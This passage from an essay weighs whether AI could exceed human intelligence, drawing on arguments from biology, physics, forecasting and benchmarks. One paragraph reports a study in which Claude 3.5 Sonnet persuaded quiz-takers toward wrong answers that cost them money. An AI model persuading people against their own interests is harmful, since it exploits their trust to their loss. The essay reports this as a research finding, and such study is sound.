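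This leads to the testable prediction that machines will never improvise a solution to a practical problem by using objects in new ways, unless the solution was already implicit in their programming. Roli and colleagues write, "Algorithms cannot jury-rig". New Caledonian crows and chimpanzees can improvise in this way. Roli and colleagues also predict that simulated evolution will always stall at some level of complexity, as they say it has in programs such as Avida, whose digital "organisms" compete and reproduce.

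Roli and colleagues are right that blind search is hopeless. If a robot can make ten different movements and the solution is a particular sequence of 20, there are 10²⁰ sequences to try, which would take about 3 trillion years at one a second. But a robot that has learned that hard edges break shells doesn't have to search blindly, and a person who cracked a coconut on an engine block would use the same knowledge. They accept that an algorithm could find the solution from such knowledge, but they don't count this as discovering a new affordance. If they treat every success as implicit in what the machine already had, no observation could refute their claim.

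The claim that algorithms only make deductions is also misleading. A computer follows fixed rules at every step, but its conclusions don't have to follow logically from its data. A program given data on a thousand black ravens can calculate that the next one will probably be black, and that prediction can be wrong. The program also doesn't have to start with categories such as ravens or engine blocks. It can start with just pixels and motor commands and learn other categories from them, much as people can use 26 letters to write about things nobody had thought of when the alphabet was invented.

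Roli and colleagues conclude that some of what organisms do is uncomputable. But something can be computable even if nobody can list it in advance. Nobody can list every possible English sentence, yet a short program can produce new ones forever. For any finite record of a crow's behaviour, some program could reproduce it, if only by looking it up in a table, so watching crows could never show that they do something uncomputable.

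It is also unclear why having goals of one's own should matter to performance. Roli and colleagues say that an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so nothing it does comes from the history of its internal organisation. A commenter on LessWrong, in *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, replied that a language model's trained weights hold plenty of that history, and that "history of its internal organisation" seems to be a roundabout term for "memory". Roli and colleagues make a better point, that people choose what a machine's training rewards. But evolution gave animals their basic drives, and employees can do brilliant work towards goals that their employers chose. Similarly, a person gave Claude Fable 5.2 its overall goal, but it chose its newsletter business itself.

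A fair test would need unfamiliar objects, because language models may have read about the engine block and the coconut. ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close, although its unfamiliar environments are not physical. GPT-6 Astra's score, even with the testers' neutral software, is evidence that an algorithm can work out what to do in a situation nobody prepared it for. Roli and colleagues could answer that people designed the environments and decided what counted as success. A robot that built a tool from unfamiliar junk would be stronger evidence against their argument.

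They admit that observers may be unable to tell real agency from a sophisticated imitation, in which case their argument "may be of no practical importance". They reply that their account of agency is still better because it also explains how organisms maintain and repair themselves. That gives biologists a reason to use the account, but it doesn't identify a task that the imitation would fail. They also accept that algorithms may achieve "quite impressive and general abilities", and that robots built from living cells might escape the limits on algorithms.

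### Which arguments predict failure

| Argument | Does it predict a limit on performance? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Running a program is not enough for understanding (Chinese room) | No | No performance, however good. A convincing theory on which understanding consists of computation would |
| Experts do not follow rules (Dreyfus) | Yes, for programs built from stated rules | A program made only of rules that experts stated, and as skilled as they are across their field |
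| Human-like generalisation requires a body (Dreyfus) | Yes, for machines without bodies | A machine without a body that judges relevance as people do. Language models often do this in conversation |
| Machines cannot acquire tacit skills (Denning) | Yes | A machine that learns a skill nobody can state, as machines have with face recognition |
| Machines cannot feel or care (Denning and Rousse) | Not by itself | No performance, unless some task requires feeling |
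| Algorithms cannot find new uses for things (argument from life) | Yes, if critics say in advance what would count as new | A robot that solves an unfamiliar problem in several steps with objects it has never used |
| Only living things have goals of their own (argument from life) | Only if assigned goals make an agent less capable | As a limit on performance, a machine with assigned goals that matches people at every task |

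## Whether there is room above human intelligence

A superintelligence would have to be far better than people, not just equal to them. Whether a machine could be depends on how far human performance falls short of the best possible, and on whether one system could be better than people at many things at once.

### Speed, numbers and quality

The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* summarise Bostrom's account of three forms a superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, and adding more of them or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do work that chimpanzees can't.

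Speed is the easiest advantage over humans to imagine. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person would do a year of human thinking in 32 seconds. If a machine could match the best human in every field, very little more would be needed to exceed them, because engineers could run the same program on faster hardware. But speed alone doesn't add abilities that a mind lacks, so a dog that thought a million times faster would still not learn algebra.

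Speed is also less useful when the work involves waiting. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with six years of thinking and four of waiting for trial results. A mind a million times faster would need four years and about three minutes, so it would finish only 2.5 times as fast. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium), Kevin Kelly calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". He points out that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing literature. A better thinker could reduce the waiting somewhat by choosing better experiments. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, adds that robots could gather data faster than people, but accepts that some bottlenecks would remain.

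Adding people helps most when a task divides into parts. Ten people looking for one fact on the internet find it only a little sooner than one person does. A fast mind can do the work of a slow team by taking each member's part in turn. The team can't match that mind's speed when every step depends on the one before.

Science may be a discouraging example of what adding more people can do. In the discussion below the notes, a reader called PhilGoetz reported counting significant advances in four published lists and finding that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed organisation, because scientists can't read most of what other scientists write. Another reader, who worked on graphene, thought the easy discoveries had been made first. The original experiment, which led to a Nobel Prize, needed little more than a flake of graphene and a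 few wires, but a publishable experiment some years later needed sheets of graphene and boron nitride stacked in exact positions without any dirt.

On either explanation, a million AI scientists would make far fewer than a million times as many discoveries as one. They would run out of easy discoveries too, though they might suffer less from bad organisation because, as Genewein and colleagues note, identical AI systems can share what they learn directly, without writing it up and reading it.

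Even so, speed and numbers would probably be enough to meet Bostrom's definition if the machine started from the level of the best humans. The definition compares cognitive performance, not how long it takes to bring a drug to market, and human scientists have to wait for trials too. A system that did six years of expert thinking in three minutes would greatly exceed any expert at the thinking part of the job.

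### Nerves, wires and heat

A superintelligent machine needs hardware that outperforms the brain. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, according to *Scales*, a book chapter on emulated minds, while signals on circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, which is at least a million times faster. Bostrom compares a neuron's peak firing rate of about 200 times a second with a processor's two billion cycles a second, which is ten million times as many.

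A fast nerve signal takes about 1.25 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide, and an electronic signal can travel nearly 190 kilometres in that time. Engineers could build a brain-sized machine that communicated internally a million times faster than a brain, or one 190 kilometres across that communicated as quickly as a brain does, but they couldn't have the full benefit of both size and speed. Sandberg (2018) observes that technology has already reached the fundamental limit on communication speed but seems far from any such limit on computing power. A message to the far side of the Earth takes at least 67 milliseconds, which would feel like more than 18 hours to a mind running at a million times human speed.

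Computation also produces heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least this much energy:

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain's 20 watts would therefore pay for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

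If each operation erases 1,000 bits, then 20 watts could in theory support about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which is 70 times Carlsmith's highest estimate for the brain. A machine can also use more than 20 watts, and a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. Computers that avoid erasing bits could in principle get below Landauer's limit, though nobody has built a practical one.

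These figures show that the brain is nowhere near the physical limits on signalling or computing, but not how much more intelligent a machine could be. A machine with faster components than a brain won't necessarily think faster, because a brain has billions of neurons working at once. On Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for spiking neurons, a person emulated on a leading supercomputer would think no faster than anyone else, although the components would be ten million times faster than neurons. Extra computation also helps only if a program can use it well. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, even chess, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently.

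People also produce results slowly. Zheng and Meister (2024) put the overall information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second, although the senses take in about a billion. A typist working at 120 words a minute types about ten characters a second, and each carries roughly one bit because English is so predictable. At that rate, typing out a 100,000-word novel takes 14 hours, whereas a language model can take in several books in seconds. But Neil Lawrence, whom Genewein and colleagues cite, argues that this bottleneck forces people to form deep, abstract models of the world and of each other, and that machines without it may not form them. Models seem to learn many of the same abstractions from human text anyway, though it is unclear whether they learn enough of them.

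### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, whose principle about simulating physical systems supports the match claim, thinks that machines can't surpass people in one important respect. He holds that humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. In outline:

1. A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory.
2. The human brain is a universal computer.
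3. To understand an explanation is to run a suitable program.
4. So a human can understand whatever any other mind can, given enough time and memory.
5. People can add to their speed and memory with technology, so they need not fall behind for good.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch concluded that humans and AGI "have the same range". He gave the example of someone who couldn't feel love because part of their brain was missing. He reasoned that a device that sent the same signals and adjusted the same chemicals as the missing part would let them feel it.

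If Deutsch is right, Bostrom's comparison with chimpanzees and Chalmers's with mice are misleading, because humans would differ from other animals by being universal, and nothing can be more than universal. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his expectation that AI will arrive in a "jump to universality", not by gradually getting better at imitating people.

The claim that understanding consists of running a program is open to doubt, and Searle would reject it. A person who worked through a superintelligence's program with pen and paper would get its answers, but might understand them no better than Searle understood Chinese in his room. Deutsch could reply that the program has to run in the person's brain, not on paper. But the brain has a fixed amount of memory, and nobody knows how to load an arbitrary program into it. One reply to the quotation is that a truly universal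 machine has infinite memory and unlimited programmability, and that humans have neither.

Deutsch states the condition "given enough time and memory" on the Oxford Martin School's website, and this condition also allows enormous differences in practice. If a machine thinks a million times faster than a person, one day of its reasoning would take the person about 2,700 years.

Memory matters because people can hold only about four unrelated items in mind at once. Suppose a discovery depends on noticing how three facts out of 1,000 fit together. There are about 166 million ways to choose three, and a person who considered one a minute without sleeping would need 316 years to check them all. Experts do much better because they have a sense of which facts belong together, but a machine could have both that sense and a larger memory.

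Errors accumulate in long chains of reasoning. Someone who makes one mistake in every 1,000 steps has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing 10,000 steps without a mistake. They could do every step twice and redo it whenever the results disagreed. If the mistakes were independent, this would raise the chance to about 99%, for roughly twice the work. So people can often make up for unreliability or a poor memory by taking more time. This supports Deutsch's view that the differences are only of degree.

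But differences of degree would be enough for AI to exceed human intelligence. Anyone could in theory work out perfect chess by hand, since the rules are simple and the number of positions is finite, yet Magnus Carlsen still loses to a program on a phone. Deutsch's remaining defence is that people could increase their own memory and speed. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, questioned how far that could go. Even if it could go a long way, the resulting minds would be partly machine and would greatly exceed the best humans alive today, so there would still be room above current human intelligence.

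### Headroom

Headroom is the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best possible performance. Tic-tac-toe has none. Nielsen's definition of superintelligence excludes tasks where humans are already near the best possible performance. Draughts has a little headroom. Marion Tinsley, its greatest player, lost only a handful of games in more than 40 years. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

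Chess turned out to have a lot of room above human ability. Even the programs that had overtaken Magnus Carlsen by 2016 could be improved on. The following year AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest programs in the world, and won 28 without losing any. While humans were the best players, nobody knew how much better chess could be played, because there was no stronger player to compare them with.

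Mathematics also seems to have room above human ability. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis after many mathematicians had failed. Because a person took part, the proof doesn't show what a machine could do alone, but it does show that the best unaided humans had not reached the limit.

Kelly asks why human intelligence couldn't already be the maximum. He observes that temperature, speed and every other physical quantity have limits, and infers that intelligence does too. It probably does, and AIXI's score is one theoretical maximum, but the limit could be far above the human level. A reader of The Intrinsic Perspective pointed out that machines can travel far faster than people even though the speed of light limits them both. Evolution also had to build the brain out of cells, power it with food and fit it through the birth canal. None of these restrictions applies to a computer,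 so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the limit for all minds were at the human level.

### Why some things stay unpredictable

Prediction has firmer limits, because in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. A simple example starts with a number between 0 and 1. Each step multiplies it by ten and drops the digit before the decimal point. Starting from 0.7305182946, the next numbers are 0.305182946, 0.05182946 and 0.5182946.

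A forecaster who has measured the starting number only as 0.730 knows that the next number begins 0.30 and the one after that 0.0. After three steps the forecaster knows nothing, even though the rule is perfectly simple and they have made no mistakes in applying it. Now suppose a superintelligence measures the start to 12 decimal places. Its measurement is a billion times more precise, but its forecast runs out after 12 steps, only four times as far ahead. In general, a forecast remains useful for about

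T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

where δ is the error at the start, Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate and λ is the rate at which errors grow. In the example, errors grow tenfold at each step, so λ is ln 10. Because of the logarithm, each further step requires another tenfold improvement in measurement. No amount of intelligence gets round this.

However, the formula sets a limit on how far ahead anyone can predict without showing how close people already are to it. A forecaster with a poor model of the system will fail well before T. It is also often possible to control a system without predicting it far ahead. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on a palm will lean in ten seconds, but people can learn to keep it upright by watching it and moving their hand. A machine with quicker reactions could balance a much shorter stick.

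### Forecasting and persuasion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people are already near the ceiling at some tasks that matter much more than draughts. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their main reason is that much of the error in such tasks comes from chance, which nobody can remove.

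It is hard to tell how much of the error is due to chance. Researchers often grade forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that a certain kind of event happens 70% of the time and human experts can't tell one case from another. Their best forecast is always 70%, and their average score will be

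0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

Some of the rest, which they might put down to luck, could be due to missing information. Suppose a machine that reads every local newspaper can divide the cases into two equal groups, one where the chance is 90% and one where it is 50%. Its average score would be 0.17.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares language models with people on questions about future events. In October 2025, superforecasters (people with exceptional prediction records) scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101, where lower is better. The institute extrapolated that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt only that AI will get well ahead, so a tie would not refute them. It would be good evidence of a ceiling if several generations of models reached the superforecasters'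 score and then stopped improving, and evidence against one if models took a clear lead that kept growing.

The evidence on persuasion is somewhat against them. In 2025 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had people take an online quiz for money while either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into particular answers. The model was more persuasive than the human persuaders, who were also paid for success, even when it argued for wrong answers that cost the quiz-takers money. But the human persuaders weren't trained professionals, and a small quiz bonus is a weak test of whether people will act against their own interests. Talking someone out of their savings may be much harder for both machines and people.

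Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about both tasks, a few ceilings don't make superintelligence impossible, because Bostrom's definition requires superiority in *virtually* all domains. It would be impossible only if there were ceilings near the human level across a large share of what people do.

### Whether intelligence is a single scale

Another objection is that "above human intelligence" doesn't mean anything. In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter write that there is "no single ladder" that humans and machines are climbing. They say AI already far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. Kelly compares the ladder of intelligence to the old idea of a ladder of evolution with humans at the top. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could. Nobody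 has found a way to rank a squirrel, a parrot and an octopus by intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that putting all minds on one scale requires dividing thinking into types of task, scoring each type and deciding how much each one counts. Equally reasonable methods could give the same system very different scores. They expect AI to be "strange", combining superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make.

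They are right about systems with mixed abilities. In this invented example, the top row gives the best human's score in each field.

| | Mathematics | Diagnosis | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Machine A | 95 | 40 | 85 |
| Machine B | 95 | 90 | 99 |

If all three fields count equally, machine A averages 73 and the best humans average 70. If diagnosis counts double, machine A's average falls to 65 and the humans' stays at 70. Whether A is more intelligent than the best humans depends on the weights, and nobody can say which weights are correct. But machine B scores higher than the best humans in every field, so we can say it exceeds them without choosing weights or a single scale.

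In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander defends the ordinary use of the word "intelligence" with a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, who pretend to prove that machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions. A cruise ship is bigger than both a short, fat person and a tall, thin one, even though it is unclear which of the two people is bigger.

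A cruise ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person, so the comparison works only if AI can surpass people on nearly every dimension. Alexander's evidence is that abilities tend to rise together. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. This shows that models that are better than others at one thing are usually better at the rest. It doesn't show how any of those abilities compare with people's, and an ability could improve with every new model while remaining far below the human level. Alexander expects continued improvement to bring even the weakest abilities past that level eventually, which assumes that none of them stalls first.

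### Trade-offs

Kelly thinks there must be trade-offs between abilities, because "you cannot optimize every dimension". He predicts that AI systems will together exceed people in many ways, but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He says the same is true of physical strength and skill. After two centuries of industry, machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no single machine beats an average human at everything physical.

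Erik Hoel, the neuroscientist who writes The Intrinsic Perspective, uses an analogy from biology to argue that superintelligence can be defined but not built. He imagines an organism that is fitter than every existing species in that species' own habitat. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, multiply faster than other bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel says that one can define such a creature but not build it. His argument relies on a looser principle than the no-free-lunch theorem, namely that getting better at some things makes a mind worse at others.

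Trade-offs of this kind are real, but a system only has to get worse at one thing to get better at another if it is already as good as its resources allow. The reader who compared intelligence with speed also pointed out that people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. Humans may be as far from that limit as lizards are.

Software also avoids many of the trade-offs that affect bodies. An animal can't have thick fur for the Arctic and bare skin for the desert, but a computer can store a thousand specialised programs and run whichever one it needs. A phone can take photos, show maps, do arithmetic and play chess at champion level without doing any of these worse because it can do the others. Someone still has to choose the right program for a new problem, and a machine that could do this reliably would itself need considerable general ability. Hoel has since acknowledged that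 individual AI systems now do well at many tasks without switching between modules, and he expects human-equivalent AI in his lifetime, though not superintelligence.

A superintelligence has to outperform humans, not other machines. Kelly and Hoel are probably right that a specialist will usually beat a generalist with the same resources, but a general system that lost every game to the best chess program could still beat Magnus Carlsen.

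## Whether narrow systems lead to general ones

Even if minds far above the human level are possible, today's AI might not lead to them. AlphaZero's skill at Go and a language model's skill at mathematics could be steps towards general intelligence or impressive dead ends. Dreyfus raised this doubt when AI research was about ten years old.

### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, compared such predictions with the results. In 1960 a chess program that Simon had helped write lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves. Machine translation began well, with an automatic dictionary in 1954, but ten years and about $16 million later nobody had a system that translated well.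 Dreyfus saw the same pattern elsewhere in AI, where researchers quickly solved the easy part of a problem and then made very little progress.

Two other AI researchers, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, still reported progress, which they defined as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition a man who climbs a tree is making progress towards the moon. *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming this mistake the "first step fallacy". The mistake is to treat early success as evidence that the whole project will succeed, when there may be a serious obstacle ahead that the early success did nothing to remove.

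The size of an advance doesn't show whether it is a first step toward a more distant goal. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket rose only about 12 metres in 1926, while the tallest known tree is about 116 metres high. But the rocket was a better start toward reaching the moon than climbing a tree, because rockets work without air and bigger ones go higher. The equivalent in AI would be a method that works on new kinds of task without much redesign and keeps improving as the tasks get harder. A method is more like tree-climbing if it relies on something peculiar to one task, such as the small number of legal moves in draughts.

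Dreyfus made his doubts testable by dividing intelligent activity into four areas and predicting how far digital computers would get in each.

| Area | Examples | Prediction in 1965 | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memory games, word-by-word dictionaries | Programmable | Programmed |
| Simple formal problems | Tic-tac-toe, draughts | Programmable | Perfect play |
| Complex formal problems | Chess, Go, difficult proofs | Programmable only to a small extent | Superhuman chess and Go, and proofs of famous conjectures |
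| Informal activities | Riddles, translation, recognising distorted patterns | Not programmable | Language models translate and solve riddles, and neural networks recognise faces |

Digital computers have succeeded in all four areas, so Dreyfus was wrong about their limits, but he was largely right about the programs of 1965. He quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who suspected that translation and pattern recognition would need a computer whose parts had no simple, easily described function. This describes a neural network fairly well, although ordinary digital computers turned out to be able to run one. Programs made of explicit rules had stopped making progress, and the later successes came mostly from a different method.

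### From one game to many tasks

The chess computer Deep Blue used chips designed for the game and knowledge that its engineers had added with help from grandmasters. Very little of this was useful for anything else. In 2015 DeepMind published a program that learned 49 Atari video games from the screen image and the score. The engineers used the same design and settings for every game, but they trained a new network each time, so a network that could play one game could not play another. AlphaZero likewise used one method to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but the method produced a separate player for each.

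In 2022 DeepMind trained a single network, Gato, on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of them. Gato could do a wide range of tasks at a modest level, but the engineers had chosen all of them in advance.

Language models went further because nobody had to specify their tasks in advance. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next piece of text, but it could also translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic when a user showed it a few examples. Its successors also write programs, interpret images and carry out long projects with software tools.

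A narrow system can contribute to a general one without becoming general itself. Language models did not get their breadth from better game-playing, and another billion games of Go would not have taught AlphaZero French. But part of the game programs' method was useful elsewhere. Developers now also train language models by trial and error, rewarding them for correct answers in mathematics and programming much as they rewarded AlphaZero for winning.

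### Whether abilities rise together

The study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto that Alexander cited is evidence that different abilities are related. If they were unrelated, each would need its own breakthrough. The researchers collected the test scores of dozens of openly available language models and applied principal component analysis, a method for finding a few underlying numbers that account for most of the differences between models.

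Suppose three models score as follows on tests of grammar, general knowledge and programming:

| | Grammar | Knowledge | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Model B | 50 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Model C | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 |

In this example, grammar is always 10 points above the average and programming 10 points below, so the average determines every score and a single factor explains all the variation. In the study's real scores, the main factor explained about 80% of the variation, and three factors together explained about 97%.

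This correlation doesn't show that improving one ability improves the others. Among children aged 4 to 16, height, vocabulary and running speed rise together because all three increase with age, but learning words doesn't make a child taller. Similarly, some models in the study had far more training than others, and more training on varied text could improve many separate abilities at once. The correlation may still be enough to support the reach claim, since developers can give a model more training whether or not its abilities depend on each other. But the result covers only the abilities that the tests measured.

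Tests of other abilities give mixed results. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led both a broad index of AI performance and ARC-AGI-3, the test of learning in unfamiliar environments, as one would expect if general ability were improving. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's own capabilities index.

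### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests whether AI agents can do whole jobs, using 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

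In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months. The same general-purpose models improved at both exams and jobs. This makes it much harder to argue, as a sceptic reasonably could have in 2025, that AI is good at exams but nearly useless at jobs, and that better exam results will never change this.

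The index leaves out a lot of work because it has no projects that require working in a team or talking to the client along the way, as tutoring and project management do. The model might be able to do nearly all the projects in some fields and almost none in others, so 41.3% doesn't mean it can do 41.3% of every job. It also fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects.

### SuperARC

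*SuperARC*, a test published in *Nature Communications* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026), seems to show the opposite trend, with newer models doing worse than older ones. It is based on the idea that understanding something means being able to compress it. Newton's laws, for instance, replace enormous tables of planetary positions with a few short equations, which also predict where the planets will be next. In the test, a model therefore has to give a formula that reproduces a short sequence of numbers.

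For the sequence 0101010101, a model could answer in three correct ways. It could copy the sequence out. It could list the positions of the 1s, which are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Or it could give a real rule, such as "write 01 five times", which someone could also use to continue the sequence. The score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

where:

- ρ₁ is the share of sequences for which the model gives a real rule.
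- ρ₂ is the share for which it lists positions.
- ρ₃ is the share for which it copies the sequence.
- δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ compare the complexity of the sequences with the complexity of each kind of answer. They lie between 0 and 1, and a higher value means better compression. Plain copies, which compress nothing, get about 0.71 to 0.76.

Wrong answers score nothing. The main results, for 100 sequences of 0s and 1s, cover 28 language models. These are some of them:

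| Model | Real rules | Positions | Copies | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| ChatGPT-4o-Mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

Only two of the 28 models found a real rule, and 15 scored zero. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), the senior researcher, Hector Zenil, agrees that newer models did worse because companies optimise them for tests based on human intelligence, to the detriment of deeper kinds of intelligence.

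Another explanation is that the newer models attempted something harder. Any of these models can copy a short string of 0s and 1s, so ChatGPT-5.2 could easily have matched ChatGPT-4o-Mini's score by copying. It probably tried to find a rule and failed. A failed attempt scores less than a copy, so the fall from 0.008 to zero may reflect a change of approach. Failing 100 times out of 100 is still a bad result, but it isn't good evidence that the newer models are less intelligent.

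A low score also doesn't show that a model is less general than a person. The results include no human scores, and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues don't necessarily expect people to do well. The top score of 1.000 went to their own method, which scores perfectly "by design". It uses a database of very short programs and their outputs, and it can't hold a conversation or plan a journey, so a narrow system can get full marks on their test. The researchers acknowledge that a system could excel at SuperARC without common sense or social intelligence.

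The choice of sequences also affects the scores. When Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues included sequences of ordinary whole numbers, the models scored much better. The researchers attributed this to memory, since a model may have seen the Fibonacci numbers thousands of times, and sensibly kept such sequences out of the main results. But some strings of 0s and 1s have no pattern to find, so copying them is the best possible answer, yet it scores at most a hundredth of a point.

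### What benchmark scores are worth

Landgrebe and Smith, who think nobody can model human intelligence well enough to build AGI, also deny that high test scores are evidence of general ability. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems taken from real software projects. By early 2026 the best models scored about 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked. That February, OpenAI announced it would stop reporting the results.

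OpenAI audited 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests rejected working solutions. OpenAI also found that models from several companies could reproduce some official solutions from memory, presumably because the problems and solutions were on the internet.

Tests that reject good solutions understate a model's ability, while memorised solutions overstate it. If nobody could fairly pass any of the 82 flawed problems, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The figure of 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit deliberately examined problems that a model had failed.

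SWE-bench Pro, a later version that includes private code, gives some idea of how much memorization had helped. When it came out, leading models scored about 23% on it, compared with over 70% for similar models on the old version. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the new problems were also longer and harder, so memorization explains only part of the difference.

Companies can also inflate scores without memorised answers. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. Landgrebe and Smith cite evidence that some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and luck typically moves a score up or down by 10 points. On average, the best score will be about 15 points too high. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good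 measure once people target it.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that the faults weaken the case for general intelligence in machines but "do not by themselves supply an empirical case against its possibility". They also accept that models keep improving, though more modestly, on tests designed to prevent memorisation.

### Answers that nobody could have memorised

A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. Nautilus describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model supplied the main idea, and leading mathematicians checked the proof. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof about a much more famous problem, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. It shows that a solution can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They also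 list examples outside mathematics. One AI system found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers. Another translated a program of about 500,000 lines into a different programming language in under two weeks.

A faulty benchmark can't explain these results. But the reported successes may have followed many failures, so they show that models can solve new problems, not how reliably they do so.

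Zenil says that the systems behind such proofs are no longer pure language models, because developers have connected them to software that follows exact logical rules. He also told Nautilus that pure language models had taken AI further than he expected. If he is right about the proofs, a language model alone may not be enough for general intelligence. The reach claim doesn't require it to be enough, because the claim allows people to add anything to existing AI.

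Success in these examples was also fairly easy to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, a security flaw can be tested by trying to exploit it, and a translated program's behavior can be compared with the original's. The examples are therefore better evidence that AI can go beyond its training material than that it is general.

### Tasks that are hard to check

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended tasks. Their evidence includes a trial in which leading AI agents carried out open-ended research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. They still expect AI to keep improving quickly.

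Training by trial and error is a likely reason for such a gap. If a program can check a proof in one second, it can grade 86,400 attempts in a day, while a reviewer who needs half a day to judge a research paper can grade two. The reviewer may also be wrong, since it can take years to find out whether an idea was good. Developers can therefore give models far more practice at proofs than at choosing a worthwhile research question.

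The gap can grow even while models improve at both kinds of task. Suppose that over a year a model's score rises from 40 to 90 on checkable tasks and from 5 to 30 on open-ended ones. The gap has grown from 35 points to 60, although the open-ended score is six times what it was. If the open-ended score kept rising, the gap would eventually have to shrink, because the checkable score can rise by only 10 more points. To show that open-ended work is out of reach for current methods, Kapoor and colleagues would need to find that scores on it stay near the bottom while all other scores improve. They plan to repeat their trials with newer models, which should help settle the question.

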